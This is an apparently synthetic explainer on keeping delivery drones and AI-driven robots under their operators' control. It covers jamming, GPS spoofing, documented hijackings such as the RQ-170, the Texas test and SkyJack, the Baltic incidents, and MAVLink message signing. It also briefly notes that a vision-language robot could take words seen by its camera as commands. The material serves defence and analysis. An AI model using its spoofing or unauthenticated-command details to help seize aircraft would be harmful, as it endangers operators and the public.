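# Keeping AI-driven robots under their operators' control when command channels are attacked

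## What is a robot's command channel, and what does it mean to take one over?

A robot's command channel is any path by which it receives instructions that change its behaviour. For a drone, the obvious one is the radio link to its pilot, but most modern robots have several, such as a local network, a setup interface for first connecting a phone or laptop, and a cloud service run by the maker. An outsider who gets into one of these may be able to watch the robot, stop it from working, or direct what it does, but only directing it is a takeover. The robot's legitimate operator is the party entitled to direct it at a given time.

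Delivery drones are a convenient example because many are already flying. *Wing Drone Delivery* (Raju, 2026) reports more than 800,000 commercial deliveries by Wing, which is owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet. Wing's aircraft weighs 5.3 kilograms, can carry about one kilogram and cruises at 104 kilometres an hour. Suppose a smaller firm runs a similar service. A customer orders cough medicine, a pharmacy loads the parcel, and an employee of the firm sends the drone to 14 Mill Lane.

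### From the operator's screen to the motors

The employee sits at a ground control station, which is a computer with a radio attached. *Unfolding Challenges in Securing and Regulating Unmanned Air Vehicles* (Rout and Kumar, 2025) describes station software that lets the operator set waypoints, speed and altitude, and shows the drone's position and battery level. In a large service, nobody steers by hand. Wing's *Our commitment to a safer way to deliver* describes software that plans a route around obstacles and restricted airspace, and a drone that climbs to about 150 feet before setting off. Wing says its pilots work in remote centres and each oversee many flights at once. So the order to fly to Mill Lane is probably a short message containing a route and permission to start.

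That message can travel by ordinary radio, Wi-Fi, the mobile phone network or satellite. Wi-Fi is fast but short in range, while mobile and satellite links reach a drone far out of sight. An attacker must be within radio range to interfere with a Wi-Fi link, but a mobile or satellite link also passes through other companies' equipment, and someone might interfere with it there.

According to the documentation of PX4, an open-source autopilot, the message next enters the middleware, the software that carries messages between the programs inside a robot. One program posts a message under a topic, and every program that follows the topic receives it. The navigator program turns the route into setpoints, the positions that the drone should reach next. Meanwhile, an estimator uses the sensor readings to calculate roughly where the drone is and how far it is tilting. The position controller compares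 the setpoint with this estimate and works out the tilt and thrust needed to reach it. A mixer translates the result into a command for each motor, within set limits, and a speed controller on each motor carries out the command.

The drone receives the order once, but this loop runs continuously. Most of PX4's motion-sensor drivers publish new readings 250 times a second, and the controller always works from the drone's target position and its estimated position.

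PX4's controller is hand-written code, so an engineer can read its rule and predict its output for any setpoint and estimate. A learned controller is a model that turns sensor readings or instructions into plans or movements, and its rule is encoded in many numbers adjusted by training, not in code that someone wrote. *SoK* (Gong, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes three generations of robots: factory machines that repeat fixed motions, robots that plan with explicit mathematical models of themselves and their surroundings, and robots built on foundation models, which are large networks trained on broad collections of data. A language model in a robot of the third kind may only break a task into steps and leave the movements to conventional code. A vision-language-action model does both, producing robot movements from camera images and a written or spoken instruction. Hand-written code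 can fly the medicine to a coordinate, while a learned controller could follow the instruction "leave it on the porch, away from the dog" by finding the porch in the picture. But the instruction and the picture enter the same model, whereas PX4 keeps the setpoint and the measurement separate.

Neither kind of code determines how much the drone does unsupervised. *What are the applicability dates under EU regulation 2019/947 and 2019/945?*, a set of answers from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), calls a drone automatic if it flies a route fixed before take-off, with a pilot ready to intervene when something unforeseen happens. It calls a drone autonomous if artificial intelligence lets it handle such events without a pilot. A drone with a learned controller could be either, depending on whether a pilot still has to step in.

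### Other ways in

The command channel includes more than the radio link people think of. Before the first flight, someone has to pair the drone with the firm's account through a cable port or a short-range connection. Pairing through that interface can determine whose orders the drone accepts from then on.

The robot's maker may also have a channel to it. *From bits to atoms* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) divides an AI-driven robot into four layers: the sensors and motors, the middleware, the decision software, and a top layer of cloud services and data, which includes software updates sent over the air. A cloud service may reach every drone in a fleet. An update can replace the program that interprets orders, and an outsider who controls that program doesn't need to forge an order.

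Satellite navigation and the camera give the drone information about its surroundings rather than explicit orders, but false information still changes its movements. With a learned controller, the camera may even become a command channel, because a model can treat words in its view as an instruction.

*Context-Aware Operational Security for Autonomous Drones* (2026) repeats an earlier classification that groups drone attacks by whether the drone is linked to a ground station, a network, a satellite or another drone. This works well for radio, but there is no obvious category for a laptop plugged into the setup port or a sign in the customer's garden.

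### Watching, blocking, misleading and commanding

*AI-driven Intrusion Detection for UAV in Smart Urban Ecosystems* (2026), a survey of attacks on drones, mentions that someone listening to the link can learn the aircraft's location and payload. The customer loses some privacy, and the listener may be preparing something worse, but listening alone doesn't stop the drone from delivering the medicine to Mill Lane.

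Blocking usually means jamming, which drowns out a radio signal so that the receiver loses it. The employee can no longer reach the drone, which switches to its fallback behaviour, such as landing or flying home. Blocking falls short of a takeover because the jammer chooses only when that behaviour starts, while whoever set it in advance still decides what the drone does. Blocking can still do serious damage. The survey cites a 2012 drone crash with casualties in which jamming of satellite navigation was the suspected cause.

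Misleading a drone means corrupting its measurements while leaving its orders unchanged. The usual method is spoofing, which is sending a false signal that the receiver takes for a real one. The controller's two inputs are the setpoint *r* and an estimate of the drone's position. If the true position is *x* and a false signal adds an error *b*, the estimate is *x* + *b*. The controller moves the drone until the estimate equals *r*, which puts the drone at *r* − *b*. If the estimate is 50 metres too far east, the parcel lands 50 metres too far west, even though every order was genuine and every motor worked. An outsider who can choose *b* has taken over the drone, because they can choose its destination. A crude false signal that only leaves the drone wandering has more in common with jamming.

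The survey describes spoofing as making drones follow "false navigation commands", but a satellite signal contains no command, so a check on commands will not catch a false signal.

The outcome does not always reveal an attack. Feng and colleagues note that random faults are usually treated as a safety problem and deliberate attacks as a security problem, but that both often have the same result. For example, a hostile laser pulse and an unlucky reflection can trigger the same failure in a robot's laser ranging. If a delivery robot leaves a parcel in the wrong garden, that alone is weak evidence of a hijacking.

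Commanding is the clearest case. The outsider sends an order that the drone accepts, or plants software that issues such orders from inside, and the drone flies to an address the outsider chooses. Malware that only copies the delivery records counts as watching, no matter how deeply it is embedded in the machine.

US law also distinguishes blocking from commanding. The federal counter-drone statute, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, lists disrupting control of a drone and seizing or exercising control of it as separate powers.

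### Checking an order

When a drone receives a command to fly to 14 Mill Lane, authentication is the check that the command came from a holder of the right secret and that nobody has altered it. If the drone skips this check, a stranger with a suitable radio can send it somewhere else.

Integrity means that the order arrives unaltered. It fails if the order leaves the firm's station correctly and someone along the way changes 14 to 41. In practice, one calculation usually checks both the sender and the integrity of a message, but the two are worth separating because a message from the right sender can still be altered on the way.

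After authentication, authorisation determines whether the identified sender may give a particular command. The pharmacy's clerk has a login for releasing parcels. If that login also allows changes to destinations, the clerk can redirect the medicine even when authentication works correctly.

An order can also be genuine, permitted and out of date. An outsider might record Monday's order and send it again on Tuesday, which is called replay, and the drone would set off for Monday's customer. The replayed order lacks freshness, which designers usually protect by putting a counter or a time in each message so that the drone can reject old ones.

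Availability means that a genuine order gets through when the operator needs it to. For example, if the employee orders the drone to land because an ambulance helicopter is approaching, a jammer could keep the order from arriving. Cryptography cannot get a message through a jammed signal. Strict checks can even reduce availability, since a firm that loses its keys can no longer command its own drone.

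Rout and Kumar list confidentiality alongside integrity and availability. Confidentiality keeps outsiders from reading a message. Encrypting a message's contents does not by itself prove who sent it, though it is easy to confuse confidentiality with protection against forgery.

Two kinds of methods can prove that a command came from the operator's station. With a shared key, the station and the drone hold the same secret number. The station combines the key with the message to compute a short tag, and the drone repeats the calculation to check that the tag matches. This is fast and adds little to the message, but anyone who extracts the key from the drone can also produce valid tags. If the firm put the same key in its whole fleet, one stolen aircraft exposes all the others. Public-key methods use a pair of keys. The station signs with a private key that never leaves it, and the drone checks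 the signature with a public key, which a thief can't use to forge commands. These methods need more computation and longer messages, which matters on a small aircraft. *Context-Aware Operational Security for Autonomous Drones* cites work on a lightweight signature for flight controllers, meant to stop an attacker positioned between the station and the drone. The drone must also have the right public key to begin with. Many systems use public keys to agree on a temporary shared key, then use that key for the messages that follow.

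Both families establish only that someone has a secret, not who that person is. The survey of drone attacks includes tricking operators into revealing their credentials. A thief with the employee's password passes every check above except possibly authorisation.

### Who is the legitimate operator?

Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2019/947* (2019), an operator is any person or organisation that operates, or intends to operate, one or more unmanned aircraft systems. Such a system includes both the aircraft and the unit that controls and monitors it. EASA adds that a company can be the operator while its employee is the remote pilot, whereas a hobbyist is both. On the way to Mill Lane, the firm is the operator and its employee is the pilot, so the employee's right to direct the drone comes from the firm and ends with the shift. If a former employee's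 key still works, the drone will accept commands from someone who no longer has the right to give them.

Pilots are also becoming less involved in each flight. By Raju's figures, one Wing pilot may oversee up to 32 aircraft under one set of US rules, 100 under another and 50 in Australia. *BVLOS Fact Sheet*, from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), outlines a proposed rule for flights beyond the pilot's visual line of sight. Certified operators would need an operations supervisor, responsible for overall safety and security, and flight coordinators, who would oversee flights and intervene if necessary. None of them would need a pilot's certificate. *FAA's proposed Part 108 BVLOS Rule* (2025), a summary of the public comments by the law firm DLA Piper, explains that coordinators would give high-level commands through automated systems instead of flying the aircraft directly. Some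 commenters objected that this removes human intervention as a last safeguard. It also means that an attacker would have fewer commands worth forging, but each would control more of the flight.

The FAA's proposed Part 108 rule would require operators to protect their networks from unauthorised access and to report security breaches that cause them to lose control of a drone. It is not yet law. Ryan (2026), in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*, reported on 3 December, four days before the deadline, that the final version was still under federal review.

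If the firm leases its drones, the owner may be yet another party. The maker also keeps some control over the drone long after the sale, through updates and the no-fly zones that, as Rout and Kumar note, manufacturers typically load in advance. Whether an update that forbids flights over Mill Lane counts as a legitimate order probably depends more on the contract and local law than on anything the drone can check.

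US federal agencies have had powers to act against threatening drones in flight since 2018, and a recent law extended similar powers to state and local police, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Regulating State, Local, Tribal, and Territorial Law Enforcement Actions* (2026). Certified officers may disrupt, seize control of or disable a drone if they first determine that it poses a credible threat, and their response must be proportionate. By 1 July 2026, the FBI's training centre had trained only 61 officers across 46 agencies.

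Suppose the medicine drone strays towards a packed stadium and a certified officer takes control of it. During that time, the officer is entitled to direct it in place of the firm's employee, even though the employee has a valid key and a customer waiting. Rout and Kumar want drone networks to include a regulator as a separate party, partly because authorities have few means to enforce the temporary restrictions they announce. Without a credential it can recognise, the drone cannot distinguish an officer who seizes control over the radio link from a thief.

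## How have drones been taken over in practice?

Researchers have carried out some drone takeovers in front of witnesses or published the results. Governments have reported others but withheld most of the data. A few are known only from the claims of someone who benefits from being believed. The best-known case, Iran's capture of an American spy drone in 2011, involves both an official admission and an unsupported claim.

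### The drone Iran captured

In December 2011 Iranian state television showed a nearly undamaged RQ-170 Sentinel, a stealth reconnaissance drone that the CIA had been flying near the Afghan border. Iran first said it had shot the drone down and then that it had crashed, according to the Washington Free Beacon. An unnamed Iranian engineer gave a third version in The Christian Science Monitor's *Iran hijacked US drone, says Iranian engineer*. The engineer said Iranian specialists jammed the drone's communications so that it switched to autopilot, then fed it false satellite positions until it landed 140 miles inside Iran, at a spot its navigation system registered as its home base in Afghanistan. On this account, the specialists did not have to break into the link that carried the pilots' orders. The engineer also said the drone landed hard because the site's altitude differed from the real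 base's by a few metres, which was why banners hid its underside on television.

US officials admitted losing control of the drone, and President Obama asked Iran to return it. The officials blamed a malfunction, and a senior official told Fox News that the hijacking claim was "ludicrous", but they could not explain how Iran got the aircraft in one piece. However, an official quoted by the Washington Free Beacon pointed to US reports that attributed the loss to spoofing.

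Outside experts were also divided. Robert Densmore, a former US Navy electronic warfare specialist, told the Monitor that diverting a drone this way was "certainly possible", though not easy. *RQ-170 drone's ambush facts spilled by Iranian engineer* (2011) reports that other satellite-navigation specialists doubted it, and quotes the defence analyst John Pike comparing the suspiciously intact exhibit to a parade float. In *Iran Hijacked U.S. Drone?* (2011), the law professor Jack Goldsmith wrote that the story was probably untrue.

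Two technical objections seem stronger than the argument about dents. Military satellite navigation has an encrypted signal that is much harder to forge than the civilian one. The engineer replied only that getting past it was no harder than Iran's breach of Google's security certificates, without explaining how it was done. Some aeronautical engineers also pointed out that the RQ-170 steers mainly by inertial navigation, which tracks the aircraft's own movements and needs no outside signal.

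A malfunction could have carried the RQ-170 into Iran, although the soft landing would still need explaining. Scientific American's *Better Security Measures Are Needed Before Drones Roam the U.S. Airspace* describes a US Navy helicopter drone that lost contact with its operators in August 2010 because of a software fault. Instead of turning back as programmed, it flew straight and level into the restricted airspace over Washington. The operators regained control after half an hour.

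Iran's possession of the drone is therefore officially confirmed, but its claim to have taken control of it has only some support from unnamed officials. A later Iranian claim has even less support. In 2012 the Revolutionary Guards released video of a smaller American drone, a ScanEagle, that they said they had "hunted down". The Christian Science Monitor reported that the United States denied this.

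### The Texas test

In June 2012 a team led by Todd Humphreys, an engineer at the University of Texas at Austin, showed that navigation spoofing could work on a drone. The US Department of Homeland Security had invited the team to try it at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico. The university's *Todd Humphreys' Research Team Demonstrates First Successful GPS Spoofing of UAV* (2012) reports that the researchers repeatedly took control of a hovering drone from about a kilometre away. The team's article in Scientific American gives the distance as half a kilometre and the drone's price as $80,000.

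The false signal indicated that the drone was rising. Its autopilot was set to hold a fixed altitude, so the drone descended towards the desert floor until an operator standing by took manual control and prevented a crash.

The drone descends because, as shown earlier, a misled drone ends up at *r* − *b*. While it is ordered to hover, *r* stays fixed, so if the vertical error *b* grows by one metre per second, the drone sinks at the same rate.

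Unmanned Systems Technology's *Adaptive Flight And University Of Texas Carry Out GPS Spoofing Tests* (2012) says that the test proved the feasibility of taking over an "unprotected" drone in "ideal conditions". The test was easy because the drone was hovering and relied on civilian signals, and the researchers had permission. They planned to try next on a moving drone from ten kilometres away, which would have been closer to what Iran claimed. The university's announcement said that the Iranian case had underscored the fear of spoofing without proving it.

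Ten years later, commercial drones were still vulnerable. In 2022, *An Experimental Study of GPS Spoofing and Takeover Attacks on UAVs* reported tests on popular DJI and Autel models in a controlled chamber. The researchers could mislead the drones, but to fully control speed and direction they had to carefully adjust the false signals in real time, so it is evidently much easier to throw a drone off course than to fly it to a chosen place.

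### Why a secure link doesn't protect navigation

Securing the link to the ground station protects only the drone's orders, so it doesn't stop an attacker from sending false satellite signals. The drone calculates its position from a one-way satellite broadcast that the operator doesn't run. Civilian GPS, the American satellite-navigation system, had no authentication when the Texas team wrote about it, so a receiver followed the stronger signal.

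The secure link can even make the deception harder to notice. Drones usually report their estimated position to the operator, and a wrong estimate still arrives in a properly authenticated message. The employee's map then shows a parcel arriving at 14 Mill Lane while the drone hovers over a different street.

A drone that takes orders through a fibre-optic cable instead of a radio link can still be misled if it relies on satellites for its position. Many drones also need an accurate position when a jammer cuts their radio link, because they respond by flying home.

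The protection has to be in the navigation system. Humphreys (2012), in *Taking It to the House*, told Congress that there was no "quick, easy, and cheap fix" and that even the best defences were not foolproof. Some of the defences he listed detect physical signs of forgery. A receiver with several antennas can check where signals are coming from, because a single spoofing device sends all its false signals from one direction, while real satellites are scattered across the sky. A receiver can also compare different satellite systems or watch for suspicious changes in signal strength.

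Humphreys wanted a rule requiring spoof-resistant navigation on non-recreational civilian drones heavier than 18 pounds, about eight kilograms. He also asked the government to fund a cryptographic signature in at least one civilian GPS signal so that receivers could authenticate it. He said that building a device like his team's was then beyond the average hacker, but that adaptable radio equipment was already bringing it within reach of ordinary criminals.

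### Consumer and police drones

The early demonstrations against small drones were simpler. Researchers sent orders, and the drones obeyed because nothing checked who the sender was.

In 2013 the security researcher Samy Kamkar described SkyJack, software that let one drone find and take over others in flight. It worked only on Parrot drones, which sold for under $300 and were popular with hobbyists. *Security Researcher Demonstrates It's Easy to Hijack Airborne Drones* (Rash, 2013) reported that the drones' data links were unencrypted, and Kamkar said the method would fail against an encrypted link. On a Wi-Fi link, the password that keeps strangers from reading the traffic usually also keeps them from joining the network.

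Expensive drones were not necessarily more secure. At a security conference in March 2016, Nils Rodday presented research from the University of Twente in which he took over a quadcopter that cost $30,000 to $35,000 and was used by police and fire departments. GCN (2016) describes two weaknesses. The Wi-Fi connection between the operator's tablet and a relay unit used outdated, breakable encryption. The radio chips that connected the relay unit to the drone had encryption built in, but the maker had not turned it on. An outsider could therefore intercept the operator's signals and replace them.

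The maker promised to fix the problem in its next version, but the drones that customers already owned could not download an update because they did not connect to the internet. Rodday also expected encryption to slow these drones' response to commands unless the maker added a separate chip. His former adviser, Ricardo Schmidt, concluded that the product needed a recall, according to Fierce Sensors' *Researcher Demonstrates Ease of Hacking a Police Drone*.

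Later that year the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, tested three hobby drones costing less than $200 each. All three created Wi-Fi networks without passwords and sent video and control signals unencrypted, according to the transcript of the agency's October workshop (FTC, 2016). Two allowed administrative access to the onboard computer, one of them without a password. The phone apps gave the owner either no warning or an unreliable one when somebody else connected.

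On stage, the staff watched one drone's video feed and then shut down the program that carried out its pilot's commands, which made the drone fall. This blocked the pilot's control without taking it over. A staff member said they could have sent the drone off in another direction but had chosen the simpler demonstration. Route Fifty's *FTC hacked drones in privacy demo* (2017) reports that the researchers had gained full operational control of two of the three drones. That is plausible given the missing passwords, but the audience did not see a takeover.

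None of these demonstrations caused any reported harm. A 2026 security advisory about the PX4 autopilot also concerns commands sent without authentication, so the missing check is not limited to old toys.

### Taking over a drone to stop it

Police and armies could, in principle, use the same weakness to take over a suspicious drone's control link and land the drone in an empty field. Jamming it would instead trigger whatever fallback behaviour its owner chose, and shooting it down might drop it on a crowd.

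In 2016, Jonathan Andersson, a researcher at the security company Trend Micro, presented Icarus, a device that could hijack drones by attacking DSMx, a radio protocol used in hobby aircraft, cars and boats with millions of owners. DSIAC's *Icarus Software-Defined Radio Hijacks Wide-Band Frequency-Agile Drone Control Systems* (2016) reports that Icarus could take control and lock out the owner within seconds. A summary by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, contrasts it with counter-drone tools that jam radio signals. Icarus could also recognise individual aircraft by a kind of digital fingerprint, which might help a guard tell a trusted drone from an unknown one, or provide evidence in court.

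Companies now market takeover systems to police forces and militaries, but few independent tests of these systems are public. Icarus is good evidence that a defender can seize a drone through a weak link, but it dealt with only one hobby protocol ten years ago, so it gives little support to a seller's claim to handle most drones flying today.

A device of this kind also depends on a flaw in the target's control link, so it may stop working when the drone's maker repairs the flaw. It does little against a drone that is following a stored route and ignoring its radio. A video of one successful landing lacks the information a useful independent test would provide, which includes the drone models and software versions, the number of failures, and how often the device seized the wrong aircraft.

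Letting police take over drones is hard to reconcile with ordinary security, because a poorly protected drone is easier for both police and thieves to take over. If makers authenticate every command, they make takeovers harder for both.

### Ukrainian drones over the Baltic states

In the most serious current dispute, Lithuania accused Russia in May 2026 of spoofing navigation signals to steer Ukrainian attack drones into NATO territory. Lithuania had recorded its first case on 23 March, according to Res Publica. *How Russia is turning Ukraine's drones against NATO* (Livingstone, 2026) lists three later incidents. On 7 May a drone struck an oil depot in Latvia and exploded. On 19 May a Romanian fighter jet shot down another over Estonia, the first time an allied jet had brought down a drone believed to be Ukrainian. The next day a drone alert sent people in Vilnius to shelters, closed the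 airport and emptied parliament.

UNITED24 Media, a Ukrainian outlet, reports that a French jet shot down a drone over Latvia on 8 June and that the Latvian authorities blamed Russian electronic warfare. Ukraine had already apologised to its Baltic allies for what it called unintended incidents and said its forces used only Russian airspace for their attacks.

Lithuania's main published evidence is about Russia's equipment. According to The Insider, Darius Kuliešius, deputy head of Lithuania's communications regulator, said Russia had three spoofing antennas in its Kaliningrad exclave at the start of 2025 and 36 by May 2026. He put their reach at up to 450 kilometres, according to Reuters' *Russia can falsify GPS signals deep into Europe, Lithuania says* (2026).

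Grosswald's *Russian GPS-Spoofing Infrastructure in Kaliningrad Expands 12X* reports that the regulator's data come from the positions that aircraft broadcast. This is a sensible way to measure interference from a distance, because an airliner that receives a false satellite signal may broadcast a false position. When many aircraft in one area do so at once, observers can map the affected region. Grosswald adds that the interference peaks when Ukraine attacks targets deep inside Russia.

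This evidence supports the claim that Russia can mislead receivers across much of the Baltic region, but it is much weaker evidence that anyone in Russia chose the oil depot. *Russia actively uses electronic warfare capabilities in Kaliningrad*, from Lithuania's State Security Department, describes the equipment's main purpose as preventing drone attacks. If Russia sends false signals to protect a port, a drone that misses the port might well end up in Latvia. The timing fits this explanation as well as it fits deliberate steering, because Russia would defend itself most heavily during an attack.

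Newswav's *How Ukraine and Russia's drone war spread into Europe* quotes Christina Hayward, an analyst at the Institute for the Study of War, as saying that the diversions may be accidental, or that Moscow may be sending drones into the Baltic states to damage their relations with Ukraine. The 2022 chamber tests give some reason for caution about the second possibility. If full control of a nearby drone takes constant adjustment, guiding a distant one to a particular building should be harder, but pushing it roughly towards a neighbouring country would take less precision.

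Russia denies interfering with navigation signals and calls the accusations a smear. Its foreign intelligence service has claimed, without evidence, that Ukraine was preparing to launch drones from Baltic territory. The Belarusian outlet Nasha Niva notes that The Telegraph's investigation into the diversions did not provide full technical evidence. According to RNT Foundation's *Russia attacks NATO with drones* (2026), if the report of spoofing is true, Ukraine still flies some drones that depend on GPS, and if it is false, Russia may be using the story to cover attacks with its own drones.

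That second reading became harder to dismiss in August, when Lithuania warned that Russia was planning a "false flag" operation with Ukrainian drones (Euronews, *Russia plotting 'false flag' using Ukrainian drones, Lithuania warns*, 2026). If the warning is right, wreckage of a Ukrainian model would not prove that Ukraine launched the drone, let alone that Russia hijacked it in flight.

In September a NATO jet shot down a drone over Lithuania. President Gitanas Nausėda said it was most likely a Russian drone aimed at Ukraine that Ukrainian electronic warfare had pushed off course, The Moscow Times reported in *Drone Downed in Lithuania Was Russian and Likely Aimed at Ukraine* (2026). Ukraine had an obvious reason to divert the drone, but none to send it to Lithuania.

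Officials have reported the incursions, and Russian interference is a well-supported explanation for many of them. The claim that Russia deliberately steered the drones is still only an assertion. A recovered drone's navigation log could strengthen it, particularly if the log contained a series of false positions that kept turning the drone towards one place.

### What reaches the public

In the demonstrated takeovers, the drone either accepted commands without properly checking the sender or relied on a satellite signal it could not verify, so the researchers did not have to break strong cryptography. The worst harm to people in these accounts came from the 2012 crash mentioned earlier, which neither weakness caused. A 150-kilogram reconnaissance drone hit its control station in South Korea, killing an engineer and wounding two operators. The Texas researchers thought that North Korean jamming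 had probably started the chain of events, which also included operator mistakes.

This record is a poor guide to how often takeovers happen. Researchers test drones that they can buy or borrow, and they publish successes more readily than failures. Published results can also omit what owners most need to know. Rodday signed a non-disclosure agreement to get access to the police drone and could not name its maker, so a fire department reading about the flaw had no easy way to tell whether its own aircraft had it.

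Militaries have stronger reasons to stay silent. An army that loses a drone to spoofing doesn't want to reveal the weakness, and one that captures a drone may want to use the method again. In the case of the RQ-170, Iran had a motive to exaggerate its success, and the United States had a motive to blame a malfunction. Before the drone disappeared, an Iranian general told the Fars news agency that Iran could divert satellite-guided missiles to a destination of its choice. Fars later removed the interview from its Persian-language website.

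Sometimes an intrusion becomes public only because the intruder is careless. In 2009 US forces in Iraq learned that militants had been intercepting live video from Predator drones after finding days' worth of drone data on the militants' laptops. The video was unencrypted, so the militants could download it with cheap, off-the-shelf software. They watched the video but did not control the drones.

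## Can signed commands keep strangers off a drone's control link?

The hobby drones in the early demonstrations could not check who sent a command. MAVLink, an open protocol that many drones use for commands and status reports, can check the sender, but only if someone turns that feature on. According to *Zero Trust for Multi-RAT IoT* (2026), the two dominant open-source autopilots, PX4 and ArduPilot, use MAVLink, most often over small telemetry radios. At least one robot dog has also used a protocol based on it.

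Version 1 of MAVLink has no authentication, so anyone who can transmit on a drone's frequency can give it commands. Version 2 added optional message signing with a shared key.

### The open default

Without signing or some other protection, a MAVLink drone treats a stranger's messages like its operator's. PX4's *MAVLink Security Hardening for Production Deployments* warns that anyone who can reach such a link can upload a new route, start the motors, change flight settings, delete files or crash the drone. A ground station needs most of these functions for ordinary work, so PX4 can't simply remove them.

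On 31 March 2026 this default was officially listed as a vulnerability, CVE-2026-1579. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) warns in its advisory *ICSA-26-090-02* (2026) that an attacker with access to a PX4 drone's MAVLink interface could run arbitrary commands on its onboard computer. The sectors concerned are transport, emergency services and the defence industry. CISA had no reports of anyone publicly exploiting the weakness.

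The matching entry in the public catalogue of software flaws, MITRE's *PX4 Autopilot Missing authentication for critical function* (2026), credits Dolev Aviv of the company Cyviation with the discovery. It rates the flaw's severity at 9.8 out of 10, or 9.3 on a newer version of the scale. The score is high because an attacker needs no password, no special conditions and no mistake by the operator. But it applies to attackers who can already reach the interface, so it doesn't measure how many drones are exposed.

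The catalogue entry lists only one affected version, a build of PX4 1.16.0 for simulated aircraft, but the problem it describes is much broader because it is the protocol's default. ArduPilot drones are exposed in the same way. ArduPilot's *MAVLink2 Signing* explains that other ground stations can change a drone's settings and send it commands until the owner sets a key.

PX4's developers say they left the default open intentionally, for development and testing, and that the system integrator, the company that builds PX4 into a finished drone, is responsible for securing the link. CISA does not dispute this, and the remedy in its advisory is PX4's own recommendation to turn signing on. The remaining disagreement is over whether the open default is a flaw in PX4 or a task for the integrator to finish.

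PX4's division of labour is reasonable for a project that gives away firmware and whose developers never see the finished aircraft, but it depends on integrators to secure the link. The maker of the police drone, for example, left its encryption off. Sonaglio, Ferraz and colleagues (2026), in *When Connectivity Is Not Enough*, note that some MAVLink users leave message signing disabled because that makes drones and ground stations easier to connect.

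For several years, PX4 integrators also had no built-in message signing. In *Message Signing In PX4*, a thread on the project's forum, John asked whether PX4 would ever get it, noting that the project had accepted none of the earlier proposals and that one had been open since 2021. Version 1.17 had a first form of signing, and version 1.18 reworked it.

### How signing works

The shared key is 32 bytes long. MAVLink's *Message Signing (Authentication)*, the specification, has the sender add 13 bytes to each message. One byte is a link number, which identifies the connection, such as Wi-Fi or a telemetry radio. Six bytes (48 bits) give the time, in steps of 10 microseconds since the start of 2015. The last six bytes are the signature:

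signature = first 48 bits of SHA-256(key + message + link number + time)

The plus signs mean the sender joins these pieces end to end. SHA-256 is a standard function that turns any amount of data into a 256-bit number. Changing one character of the input changes the result unpredictably, and nobody knows a practical way to work back from the result to the key. The calculation must include the time, or a stranger could put a new time on an old order.

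The drone repeats the calculation and discards the message if any of these is true:

- its result differs from the signature in the message
- the time is earlier than in the last message from the same sender over the same link
- the time is more than one minute behind the drone's own clock

The drone keeps a separate record for each link because a telemetry radio may deliver messages later than Wi-Fi does. With a single record, it would reject genuine messages from the slower link.

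Suppose the delivery firm's drone receives three messages on its way to Mill Lane:

| Message | Arrives | Time in message | Last accepted time | Signature matches? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine order to fly to number 14 | 12:00:05 | 12:00:05 | 12:00:04 | Yes | Accept |
| New order for number 14 that someone changes to 41 on the way | 12:00:10 | 12:00:10 | 12:00:09 | No | Discard |
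| Recording of the first order | 12:10:00 | 12:00:05 | 12:09:59 | Yes | Discard |

The altered order fails because the attacker can change the address but can't calculate a matching signature without the key. The replayed order has a valid signature, since the firm's own station made it, but it is too old under both time rules. In the second case the firm still has a problem, because the drone rejected the forgery but never received the real order.

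A stranger without the key could also attach random signatures to commands. There are 2^48 possible signatures, or about 281 trillion, so at 1,000 tries a second, one would pass about every 8,900 years on average.

Typical telemetry radios are too slow for an attacker to make even 1,000 tries a second. *Zero Trust for Multi-RAT IoT* gives their data rate as 19.2 to 250 kilobits per second. Adding a signature to a 41-byte command makes it 54 bytes long, so the fastest of these radios could carry fewer than 600 signed commands a second.

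These odds assume a random key. The specification also allows a key made from a password the user types in, which is only as hard to guess as the password. Someone who has recorded a signed message can test guesses on a computer without sending anything to the drone, so the radio's limits don't slow the guessing.

### Many devices, one key

When signing is on, the firm's drone accepts orders from any sender that has the key, which may include more than the ground station. PX4's *MAVLink Message Signing* requires every device that communicates through the autopilot to share one key, including any onboard computer, camera or camera mount. Any of these devices can therefore sign a message in another's name. An outsider who takes over the camera's software can use it to send a correctly signed order to fly somewhere else.

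So the signature authenticates a group of devices but doesn't handle authorisation, such as limiting what the pharmacy's clerk may order. The specification allows a separate key for each connection, but the common MAVLink software libraries support only one key per link.

Rebolo, Grilo and Ribeiro (2025), in *Secure Command, Control and Communications Systems (C3) for Army UxVs*, built a system that adds the missing permissions. The mission commander signs a credential for each connection. The credential names the sender and receiver, lists the permitted operations and has an expiry time. Small programs beside the ground station software and the autopilot wrap each MAVLink message in a secure one, so both can run unmodified. The commander can transfer a drone to another ground station by withdrawing one credential or changing what it permits.

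An enemy who captures a ground station can do only what the station's credential allows, and only until the credential expires or the drone learns that the commander has revoked it. Rebolo and colleagues expect attackers to try to delay notice of this, so short expiry times matter. Their design assumes that nobody compromises the commander's terminal or the offline computer that issues identities. When they tested a prototype, army radios took roughly a hundred times longer to respond than Wi-Fi. They therefore recommend the radios for links between commanders and ground stations, and faster connections for flying the drones.

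### Setting, changing and losing the key

A drone has no earlier key with which to check its first one. Under PX4's current rules, a drone without a key accepts the first one sent over any link, including radio, as long as it is disarmed (its motors are locked). If a stranger sends a key before the owner does, the drone rejects the owner's orders and accepts the stranger's. The owner then has to take out the memory card and delete the key.

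PX4 introduced this rule in 2026. An earlier edition of PX4's *MAVLink Message Signing* said that the drone accepted keys only through a USB cable, to stop attackers from changing them remotely. It also described a setting that applied signing to no links, all links except USB, or all links. Version 1.18 removed that setting, and signing now covers every link, including USB, whenever the drone has a key. According to the release notes, signing now follows the MAVLink standard, so any ground station that supports signing can set it up. Anyone who used signing in version 1.17 has to install the key again.

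The new rule makes signing easier to set up, but it also lets a stranger install a key by radio. MAVLink's specification advises sending keys only over a secure link such as USB. PX4 still recommends this for the first key but no longer enforces it. A drone without a key already accepts any order from a stranger, including one to crash. The new danger is that a stranger who installs a key can keep control until someone physically reaches the drone.

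The rework is stricter about changing keys. Once a drone has a key, PX4 accepts a new one only in a message signed with the old one. It also refuses any key change while the drone is armed, so even a thief with the current key can't lock the owner out in mid-flight.

Sending a key by radio could also let an eavesdropper copy it. ArduPilot's *Packet Signing* warns that its setup command sends the key to the drone in readable form.

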